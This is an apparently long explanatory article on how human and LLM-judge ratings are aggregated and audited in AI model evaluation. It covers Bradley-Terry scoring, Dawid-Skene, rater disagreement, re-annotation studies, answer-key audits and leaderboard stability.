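If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A is three times as strong as B. If B beats C in 60%, B is 1.5 times as strong as C. A is therefore 4.5 times as strong as C and should beat it in 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%, of comparisons. With more models, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Evaluators often convert these to the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means a win rate of about 64%.

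Doubling every Bradley-Terry strength leaves the predictions unchanged, so the ranking cannot show whether any model is good. Bradley-Terry also places all models on a single scale, which may not fit the data. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, it gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

A model's overall win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose model A beats model B in 80% of contests on programming questions but only 20% of those on essays. A wins 62% of the time overall if 70% of the prompts are about programming, but 38% if only 30% are. Either figure may be accurate, but neither shows which model is better in general.

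The basic Bradley-Terry model has no ties, so evaluators need a rule for them. Suppose models X and Y each meet the same rival 100 times. X wins 40, ties 20 and loses 40, while Y wins 48 and loses 52:

| Treatment of ties | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wins | 60% | 48% |
| Count as half a win | 50% | 48% |
| Leave out | 50% | 48% |
| Count as losses | 40% | 48% |

X is at least as good as the rival more often than Y is, but Y is better than the rival more often than X is. Evaluators can also forbid ties, but raters who see no difference then have to pick at random, which adds noise when an LLM judge is later checked against their choices.

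Ties can also occur when an even number of raters vote on one output. The production system that Beskorovainyi describes sends ties to a person, while the simulation breaks them by coin flip.

### Letting the strictest label win

When missing a problem would have serious consequences, an evaluator may use the strictest label any rater gives, so an output is labelled "harmful" if even one rater calls it harmful. With pass-or-fail ratings, this is the unanimity rule, under which an output passes only if every rater passes it.

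The strictest-label rule can rank two models correctly when majority vote does not. In the earlier example of a persuasive but less accurate model, a majority vote among five independent raters put B, the worse model, ahead. The strictest-label rule puts A ahead, with a score of 35.4% to B's 33.9%. Each rater accepts half of B's wrong outputs, but all five accept only 3% of them.

This rule also fails many correct outputs. If each rater independently accepts 90% of them, all five accept only 59%, and ten raters would accept only 35%. Scores therefore fall as the evaluator adds raters, and a comparison is fair only if both models had the same number. One careless or very harsh rater can also lower the scores a lot. The rule offers little protection against mistakes that all the raters miss.

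### Keeping the disagreement in the label

An evaluator can also keep the spread of ratings as the label, for instance by recording a comment as "60% toxic, 40% not toxic" instead of "toxic". But with only five ratings, the label is a poor estimate of how a population would divide, because the margin of error is about 43 percentage points either side of 60%. The split also does not show why the raters disagreed. Two groups of people may see the comment differently, or everyone may have found it hard to judge and guessed.

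The probabilities from Dawid-Skene look like figures such as "60% toxic" but mean something different. The 47% in the worked example is the chance that an output is right, assuming it must be either right or wrong. "60% toxic" is the share of people who consider an output toxic, and might still be 60% after many more ratings.

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the Dawid-Skene probabilities to score models. They estimate a confusion table for each rater as above, usually with three levels of quality: incorrect, partly correct and correct. Then, instead of giving each output its most likely label, they give it partial credit:

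credit = sum over quality levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

They call this posterior expected credit and score a model by averaging it over all outputs. In the worked example, the disputed output would get 0.47 points. The 16 outputs would score 49% overall, compared with 50% by majority vote and 44% if each output were given its more likely label.

In their simulations, the researchers knew the true scores and could vary the raters. This is what happened when they added adversarial raters, who tend to give wrong ratings on purpose:

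| | Typical score error, no adversarial raters | Typical score error, 40% adversarial | Model pairs in the right order, no adversarial raters | Model pairs in the right order, 40% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4.5 points | 9.2 points | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Dawid-Skene labels | 3.7 points | 5.9 points | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Expected credit | 4.5 points | 7.4 points | 99.9% | 99.8% |

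(The errors are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

Majority vote's scores got much worse, but Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking hardly changed. Broad rankings can stay accurate despite many bad ratings when the models are far apart. When the models were close, majority vote put 96.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 97.6% for the other two methods.

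The paper states that expected credit consistently has a smaller error than majority vote, but its results include exceptions. With three ratings per output, a realistic number, majority vote had the smaller error. Dawid-Skene labels had a smaller error than expected credit in every simulated setting. Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating raters' errors, and the partial credit adds little.

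The researchers also tested the methods on four sets of human ratings. These had no true scores, so they measured stability, meaning how little the ranking changes when only a random subset of the raters takes part. The clearest gain was on MT-Bench, where 65 raters compared answers from six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6% of answers. The standard deviation of a model's rank was 0.26 under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid-Skene and 0.20 under expected credit. With all the raters, the three methods gave the same order, though one model's score was 48% under majority vote and 62% under expected credit. The order also stayed the same under most ways of converting ties, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 swapped places under one.

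Two of the other datasets each had only two systems, which were far apart, and every method was perfectly stable on them. On the last dataset, which had 39 medical summaries and two raters, expected credit was less stable than majority vote. Two raters are probably too few to estimate confusion tables.

A stable ranking can still be wrong if the raters share a mistake. STABLEVAL also inherits the assumption that raters' errors are independent, which Bonagiri and colleagues list as a limitation.

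### Disagreement as error or as difference

Dawid-Skene and STABLEVAL both assume that each output has one true label and that a rater who disagrees with it has made an error. Other researchers see much of the disagreement as real differences between people, which a single label discards. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works and describes a shift towards this view.

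There is good evidence that some disagreement is just error. Xu and Jurgens cite research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Lasting differences in outlook cannot explain that. Some raters also rush because they earn more that way. And treating a factual mistake as a point of view can be absurd. If a proof divides by zero on line six and four of five raters miss it, the proof is still invalid, and labelling it "80% valid" would only reflect how easy the mistake is to overlook.

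The case for treating disagreement as a real difference rather than error is strongest when the rating depends on who the rater is. Suppose a joke mocks a religious minority and only one of five raters belongs to it. That rater is offended, the other four find the joke harmless, and majority vote labels it inoffensive. Dawid-Skene could make matters worse, because after enough such jokes it would estimate that the offended rater is unreliable and give their ratings less weight. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

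According to Xu and Jurgens, people's moral values affect what they find offensive, and members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2025) found that combining raters' labels partly explained the poor performance of language models that learn from examples of emotional and moral judgements. They recommended modelling individual raters instead.

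Which view fits depends on the question. A proof is either valid or not, so when raters disagree about its validity, some of them are wrong. There may be no correct answer to whether a joke is offensive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems do not apply without one. Sometimes the question is just too vague, and a more specific version has a correct answer. For example, a representative survey can estimate whether most adults in a country would find the joke offensive.

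Many evaluations mix questions of fact with questions of value. Whether a medical answer recommends more than the maximum dose is a matter of fact, but how much risk a patient should accept is partly a matter of values. It makes sense to ask about these separately and combine the ratings differently. To check which kind of question is behind a rating, evaluators can show raters what they may have missed. A rater who overlooked a division by zero will usually change their verdict when they see it, but one who finds a joke offensive may already understand it fully.

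If raters really differ, the evaluator has to decide whose views count. Under a plain majority vote, that depends on who happened to sign up. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice explicit. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, a model predicts each rater's vote from the text, information about the rater and the rater's demographic group. The evaluator then chooses the make-up of a jury and combines the predicted votes.

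Suppose 70% of the religious minority and 20% of everyone else would call the joke offensive. A jury of one member of the minority and 11 other people would, on average, cast about three of its 12 votes for "offensive". A jury of nine members of the minority and three others would cast about seven, enough for a majority. Anyone reading the result can see which jury the evaluator chose and dispute that choice.

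The votes are still predictions, and Xu and Jurgens caution that group identity does not reliably predict an individual's ratings. They also describe NUTMEG, a method that estimates a separate true label for each demographic group. It can discount careless raters within a group without treating another group's views as mistakes, but it assumes that each group has a single correct answer.

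## Re-annotation studies: what second ratings and audits find

Dawid-Skene and similar methods use only the ratings an evaluator already has. A more direct way to check a label is to have people judge the same item again. If the two labels differ, either one is wrong or the item has no settled answer. The comparison alone can't show which, because the second raters may also make mistakes.

### A hundred ratings per item

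For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new ratings for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets and called the result ChaosNLI. The items test whether a language model draws the right inference from a short text. In two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, raters read a description and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The reference label is the majority choice of five raters.

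One example pairs a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters judged the statement correct, so "correct" became the reference label. Of the 100 new raters, 93 chose "neither", presumably because people can wear headphones without playing anything. A model that answered "neither" would have been marked wrong under the original label.

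The new majority differed from the reference label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These figures are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose items on which the original raters had split three to two. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI set and 5.1% of the full MNLI set, each of which has about 10,000 items. Those are minimum figures, since re-rating the other items might have changed more labels. The third dataset, αNLI, gives a better idea of a whole test because the researchers re-rated all 1,532 of its items. The label changed on 10.6% of them, though each original label came from a single rating.

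Small panels get some labels wrong by chance. If people are split 60 to 40 between two labels, a panel of five will pick the less popular one 32% of the time, and a panel of 100 about 2% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the headphones label. If 93% of people would choose "neither", only about one five-person panel in 300 would have a majority for "correct". That will still happen to some items in a set of 10,000, so the label could be due to chance, or the original raters may have understood the task differently.

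Unstable labels matter a lot in model comparisons. Nie and colleagues found that models current in 2020 were nearly perfect on items where people agreed and barely better than guessing on items where people were divided. So the gap between two good models probably came mostly from items whose labels another panel of annotators might have reversed.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected a similar number of safety ratings on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the part they describe in most detail, 123 raters in the US each judged all 350 conversations on 16 criteria, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. A separate set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the US.

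With 104 ratings of a conversation, the margin of error on the share of people who consider it unsafe is about ten percentage points, far smaller than for a panel of five. The margin for a single racial or ethnic group is about 20 points, because the dataset has only 21 to 25 raters from each of its four main groups.

In DICES, which group agrees most depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability on one measure, but White raters agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues looked at how many raters in a group chose the group's most common answer. A group can score well on the second measure by giving one answer most of the time, as the two raters who passed 90% of outputs did in the kappa example.

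In DICES, a conversation counts as unsafe for a rater who answers "yes" to any of the questions about harm, bias and so on. Adding a question can therefore change a rater's label from safe to unsafe, but never from unsafe to safe.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Two people can rate an output differently because they want different things from it, but that explanation is less convincing when the same person rates it twice and gives different ratings.

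Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people judge the same outputs in two formats. The outputs were pairs of language model responses to 720 prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic. The 33 raters, all computer science students, received an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality". In one format, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and said how much better it was. Each student did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a new order, and two students judged each item.

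To compare the formats, the researchers converted each pair of scores into a preference for the response with the higher score:

| | Same choice | Same choice, or at least one "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, both giving scores | 54% | 86% |
| Two raters, both stating preferences | 59% | 81% |
| One rater, scores against stated preferences | 60% | 88% |

Raters agreed with themselves across formats about as often as they agreed with another person in the same format. Some of the disagreement across formats comes from converting scores into preferences, because a rater who gives both responses a 4 may still slightly prefer one when forced to compare them side by side. But on 12% of the pairs, the rater scored one response higher and said they preferred the other.

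Developers usually train reward models on preferences because they believe preferences are more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for this. Weighted kappa was 0.43 for preferences and 0.48 for scores. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did better with pairwise choices, but the comparison was with a long rubric, not a single score.

The researchers also argue that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the item, because most items that caused large disagreements in one format did not in the other. Having only two raters per item weakens this evidence, because nobody can tell an ambiguous item from one on which two people happened to differ. The overlap between formats would therefore be low even if some items really were ambiguous.

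Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that dropping the items with the largest disagreements raised kappa to 0.70 for scores and 0.72 for preferences. They take this as support for the quality of the data, but removing disagreements would raise agreement in almost any dataset, whether or not the remaining labels were good.

The study also included LLM judges. They agreed with each other more than the students did, which the researchers suggest may reflect a lack of diversity among the models. Their choices of the better response correlated moderately with the students' choices, but they agreed poorly with the students on how much better it was.

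### Ratings without an opinion behind them

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. He called such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people may choose one of two options but give the other a higher score, much as some of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did.

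Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF data, and that a reward model trained on such ratings partly learns chance effects of wording and mood. Their concern is with vague or value-laden questions, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

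The researchers first looked for people who had rated identical content more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences made up on the spot, which depend on what the rater is thinking about at the time.

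These 44 cases show that large reversals happen but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being reversals. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers treated a case as a non-attitude if they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, and then reported that all the reversals on greetings were non-attitudes. A rater clicking quickly would produce the same pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency also appears among people who pass attention checks, but nobody can tell from two scores why a rater changed their answer.

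The paper gives two different rates of inconsistent scoring for PRISM. The main text reports inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%), while an appendix reports them in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) at what it describes as the same similarity threshold. The larger count may include different responses to the same prompt, which could reasonably get different scores. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses.

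Their evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a second dataset, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of the comparisons between a rater's two scores for a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown. However, there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent.

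### The 18.6% figure

*Position* will probably be quoted most for its claim that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Those figures come from the abstract, and the paper's detailed results support smaller effects.

The researchers split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to combine the two, as 28 out of 150, though the paper doesn't explain the calculation. If so, it includes labels that changed when the researchers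 kept only the less consistent raters.

The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Removing a random half of the raters would also change some labels, but the appendix gives no figure for that.

There is a more serious problem with what "inconsistent" means here. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

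inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of their scores chosen at random

They interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the rater has weak preferences or none. Here is what the measure does with two imaginary raters, who each judge five prompts on child safety and five on theft, ordered from mild to severe:

| | Child safety | Theft | Inconsistency |
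|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater X** | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| **Rater Y** | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | Just over 1 |

Rater X, who reacts only to the topic, gets a perfect consistency score, while Rater Y, who judges the severity of each prompt the same way for both topics, would be among the first removed. This could easily happen with the real data because Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, with most in between. The average human rating rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59), so people were responding to severity.

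**Filtering can also remove sincere minority views.** The raters who were less consistent judged the prompts less harmful on average. If those ratings were sincere, removing them makes the labels stricter than the population's actual views. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms on the assumption that such disagreement often reflects real differences between people. They found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits.

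Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits did not usefully predict who was inconsistent, so their filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group in particular. But permissive raters hold a minority opinion whatever their age or income, and the filter removes more of them than of strict raters. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering on this measure produces a better reward model.

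Other filters carry less of this risk. Nie and colleagues tested raters on easy items, on which at least 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked people who got too many wrong. A rater could hold an unusual view on every contested item and still pass. Aroyo and colleagues removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. That seems sensible, though a very strict person might sincerely consider all these provocative conversations unsafe. Asking people to rate a few of the same items again some days later would be a fairer test, since a sincere dissenter should mostly repeat their answers.

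### Experts check the answer key

For questions with a correct answer, an evaluator can ask experts to check the reference labels. Checking every label is expensive, so auditors usually look for suspicious ones. Earlier methods flagged items on which a trained model had low confidence or a large error. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues had people re-label flagged items.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) instead used disagreement with LLMs to choose which labels to recheck. They drew a random sample of 160 items from each of four factual consistency datasets. Each item has a source text and a second text, and its label records whether the source supports the second text. An ensemble of four LLMs judged every sampled item. Where the ensemble disagreed with the label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing the label or the ensemble's verdict,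 then discussed any items they disagreed on.

In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The second text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." This was originally labelled as unsupported, and the experts corrected the label.

| Dataset | Labels the LLMs disputed | Labels the experts changed | Share of disputed labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
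| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

The last two columns measure different things, and an audit that covers only suspicious items provides only the last one. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong labels, and a model answers those 50 correctly but gets 50 others wrong. It will be marked as failing 100 items. An auditor who checks only these failures will find that half have wrong labels, though the rate for the whole test is 5%. If a better model, scored with the same answer key, makes only ten real mistakes, the auditor will find wrong labels in 50 of its 60 failures, or 83%.

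Because of the wrong labels, a model that answered every question in this test correctly would score 95%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of those labels.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine models that Nahum and colleagues tested. On their main measure, how well a model's scores separate supported texts from unsupported ones, GPT-4 rose from third to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model they had trained on data from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth, possibly because it had learned the errors in its training labels. The ranking also depended on the measure, since on accuracy a different small model came first under both sets of labels, with 87%.

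The design favours LLMs, however. The experts saw an item only if the ensemble disagreed with its label, so every correction moved a label towards the ensemble's answer. GPT-4 and PaLM2, two of the models that gained most, were in the ensemble. If the LLMs and the original raters had made the same mistake, the label stayed wrong and the LLMs' answers were counted as correct. If the experts were right, the true error rates are therefore probably higher than the table shows. The improvement in the LLMs' scores is also partly due to the design. Having the experts judge a random sample of the undisputed items would have shown roughly how many errors were missed.

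The experts could also be wrong. Before discussion, they agreed on 75.7% of the items they both judged, with a kappa of 0.49. Discussion raised agreement to 93.2%, but two people can persuade each other of a wrong answer. The experts also co-wrote the paper, although they judged the items without seeing the labels.

A second rating can easily be worse than the first. Nahum and colleagues also paid crowdworkers with no special training to judge 400 of the items, with three ratings per item. Even after the researchers rejected obviously poor work, the workers' kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. If an auditor had used them instead of the experts, the "corrected" answer key would probably have contained more errors than the original.

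### How much published evaluations disclose

A reader can judge the reliability of a label only if the paper describes how its authors got it. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. All of them had people evaluate long texts written by models, such as summaries, stories and dialogue. The researchers checked each paper for 20 pieces of information that someone would need to understand or repeat the evaluation. Here are some of the results:

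| Information | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the authors resolved disagreements | About 30% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |

The typical paper reported seven of the 20 items. The scoring was lenient, since a paper got credit for saying anything about an item. Some omissions are reasonable. For example, an agreement figure is less useful if the raters settled every disagreement by discussion. The researchers expected most papers to report about 15 or 16 items. Among papers that explained how they resolved disagreements, 38% used majority vote, 24% took an average and 17% sought a consensus. In the rest of the sample, a reader mostly can't tell how the ratings were combined.

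The evaluations were usually small, with a median of three raters and 170 rated samples among the papers that reported these numbers. If raters approve about half of a model's outputs, a sample of 170 gives a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, before accounting for rater mistakes. None of the papers used a power analysis, the standard way to work out in advance how many samples a study needs.

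Mei and colleagues also relied on human judgement. Five people did the coding, and most papers had only one coder, though a lead author rechecked 105 of them. In a trial on five papers, the three assistants agreed with the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The paper's sample paragraph of good reporting gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same trial. Percentages such as 46% are therefore approximate, but errors of that size would not change the finding that omissions are widespread.

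An earlier survey, *LongEval* (2023), found an even smaller share of papers reporting agreement between raters. Of 44 papers in which people had evaluated summaries of long documents, 12 (27%) gave agreement figures, although 33 had more than one rater per summary. The two surveys covered different kinds of papers, so the rise to 46% in the later one is weak evidence that reporting has improved.

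Mei and colleagues also found that half of the papers in their sample used LLM judges. Papers that checked such a judge against human ratings did not describe their human evaluation noticeably better than the others.

Missing details make it hard to repeat an evaluation. In the *LongEval* survey, only nine of the 44 papers provided the instructions or the rating interface, and only two released the raw ratings. ReproHum, a project to repeat published human evaluations, ran into this problem. Belz, Thomson and colleagues listed the obstacles in the title of their 2023 paper, "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

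## Resampling and simulation studies: when the choice of raters changes the result

Re-annotation shows that many labels would change if other people did the rating. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better can tolerate many unstable labels, as long as the changes don't favour one model. Researchers check this by resampling or simulation. In resampling, they repeatedly draw some of the existing ratings, recalculate the models' scores and count how often the result changes. In simulation, they generate artificial ratings for models whose true quality they have set, and count how often the evaluation picks the better model.

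### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref (Miranda et al., 2024) is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within a group do not vary. Jha (2026) checked this assumption in *Whose Gold?*, a single-author preprint, and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons.

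There is no expert majority when two experts disagree, so Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these, including 9.2% on which the two groups chose opposite winners. In the same analysis of 246 MT-Bench items, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

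Despite this, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. The two groups in MT-Bench also agreed on the order of its six models.

Much of the 9.2% could be due to chance rather than a difference between experts and crowdworkers. Suppose the two groups had identical tastes, and 80% of each preferred the same output in every comparison. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the pairs would still name opposite winners about 11% of the time. Shuffling the four raters between the groups would have shown how often this happens by chance in MultiPref, but Jha does not report that baseline.

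The rankings matched partly because disagreements cancel out. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, crowdworkers reverse ten of the wins and eight of the losses that experts gave a model. The groups disagree about 18 winners, but the model's win rate falls by only two points. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. By a rough calculation from the published rates, random disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point, so the choice of rater pool probably had some effect.

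The models' win rates were also far apart, spanning about 20 points, with gaps between neighbours of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Only the pair separated by 0.8 points was close enough to be at serious risk of swapping ranks.

### Would a longer leaderboard survive?

Two neighbouring models swap places if a change of raters moves the lower one up, relative to the higher one, by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this relative movement has a standard deviation of 2.6 points and assumes it is normally distributed. A pair 0.8 points apart then has a 38% chance of swapping, and a pair 4.0 points apart has about a 6% chance.

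For a whole leaderboard, Jha spreads the models evenly over the same 20 points. The published figures match this formula:

chance of at least one swap = 1 − (1 − chance for one pair)^(number of neighbouring pairs)

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

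(The third column is a reconstruction from the other figures.)

A longer leaderboard has more pairs that could swap places, and each pair is closer together. This argument holds only if the extra models fall within the same 20 points, since a leaderboard with a wider range could keep its gaps. Jha expects real leaderboards to be more tightly packed than this, which would make swaps more likely. The calculation also treats the models' shifts as independent and estimates their size from only six models. If the true standard deviation of a shift were 1.2 points instead of 1.9, which six values cannot rule out, the ten-model figure would be about 0.58.

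Another problem with the 28% figure for six models is that it assumes five equal gaps, when the real ones were uneven. If one pair had a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change in the leaderboard was at least 38%. Putting the real gaps into the same formula gives about 62%.

Resampling the actual comparisons also displaced a model 28% of the time. Jha treats this as confirming the 28% figure, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the resampling used the uneven gaps and the same raters and so measured something else. Longer leaderboards are still less stable in general, though the exact probabilities are not very reliable. A swap may also be unimportant, for example if the models in 14th and 15th place trade positions.

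### Rules for split votes

To use all 10,461 comparisons, an evaluator needs a rule for cases where the two raters in a pool disagree, and Jha tried several. Each comparison is between two outputs, A and B, and the labels favour B by 1.78 to 1.

| If a pool's two raters disagree | Expert and crowd labels differ | Opposite winners | Models ranked differently by experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
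| Choose A if either rater did, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B if either rater did, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A if either rater did, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 9.2% and 2.5% appear to describe the same 265 or so comparisons. The denominator is 2,885 when split votes are left out and 10,461 when they are counted as ties.

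The number of reversed winners is a poor guide to whether the ranking will change. Under the rule at the top of the table, which Jha used for the leaderboard, 29.8% of winners reversed and no model moved. Under the rule at the bottom, only 16.8% reversed, but four models moved. Reversals change a ranking only if they favour some models over others. Jha attributes the bottom rule's result to the imbalance between A and B, since the mirror-image rule in the row above left the ranking unchanged. Few evaluators would choose the bottom rule on purpose, but anyone publishing a leaderboard could easily check whether its ranking holds under several rules.

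### LLM judges and the crowd

Differences between raters don't cancel out when labels are used one at a time, as they are when researchers check an LLM judge against human labels. Jha tested two Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4 as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd more than with the experts. On comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in either output order, the largest difference was 6.9 percentage points (53.8% against 46.9%) and the smallest was 3.7. Over all comparisons, the differences were between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the confidence interval reached zero for two of the judges.

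It is unclear why the judges leaned towards the crowd. The experts' labels may be noisier, which would make any judge agree with them less often. Jha first proposed this explanation, then withdrew it because the judges least affected by the order of the outputs also leaned least towards the crowd. Noise should have had the opposite effect. That pattern comes from only three judges, so noisy labels could still be part of the reason. The developers may also have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no information about the training data to test this.

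The order of the outputs and the answer format mattered more than the choice of raters. Swapping the order reversed a judge's verdict on between 24% and 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, its new verdicts matched its old ones on just 47% of 500 comparisons. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" some percentage of the time therefore means little unless readers also know the rater pool, the order and the answer format.

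### More items or more raters?

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 ratings could collect one on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulates this choice, using N for the number of items and K for the number of raters per item, so the budget is N × K.

In their simulation, people rate the test items themselves, for instance by deciding whether a comment is toxic, and a good model is one that answers as people do. The simulation goes as follows:

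1. Draw the shares of people who would give an item each label, from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. Suppose that 70% would call a certain comment toxic.
2. Draw K human ratings and K answers from model A using these shares, which makes A a perfect imitation of the population.
3. Mix random noise into the shares and draw K answers from model B. If B is 30% noise, and the noise calls this comment toxic 20% of the time, B calls it toxic 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55% of the time.
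4. Score both models against the human ratings, and compare A's lead with the leads that appear when the two models' answers are randomly mixed.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. A budget is large enough if random mixing would match A's lead no more than 5% of the time.

The researchers used four metrics:

- **Accuracy:** the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer.
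- **Total variation:** the average difference between the model's shares and the raters'. For the comment above, B's true shares differ from people's by 15 points on "toxic" and 15 on "not toxic", or 0.30 in total.
- **KL divergence:** another measure of the difference between shares, which heavily penalises a model for rarely giving an answer that many raters gave.
- **Wins:** the number of items on which A's shares are closer to the raters' than B's are.

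These are the smallest budgets that worked when B was 30% noise, for two of the metrics:

| Dataset | Ratings needed for accuracy | Best K for accuracy | Ratings needed for total variation | Best K for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
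| Jobs, question 1 (tweets about work) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric. The best K for these smallest budgets was usually above 10, but for accuracy it was 1 or 2 in four of the five datasets.

The 70% comment helps to explain why more raters can make accuracy a worse metric. Both models call the comment toxic more often than not, so with hundreds of answers from each, both would be scored as correct and the score would not show B's flaw. With one answer from each, B matches a random rater less often than A does, and the money saved can pay for more items on which to detect the difference.

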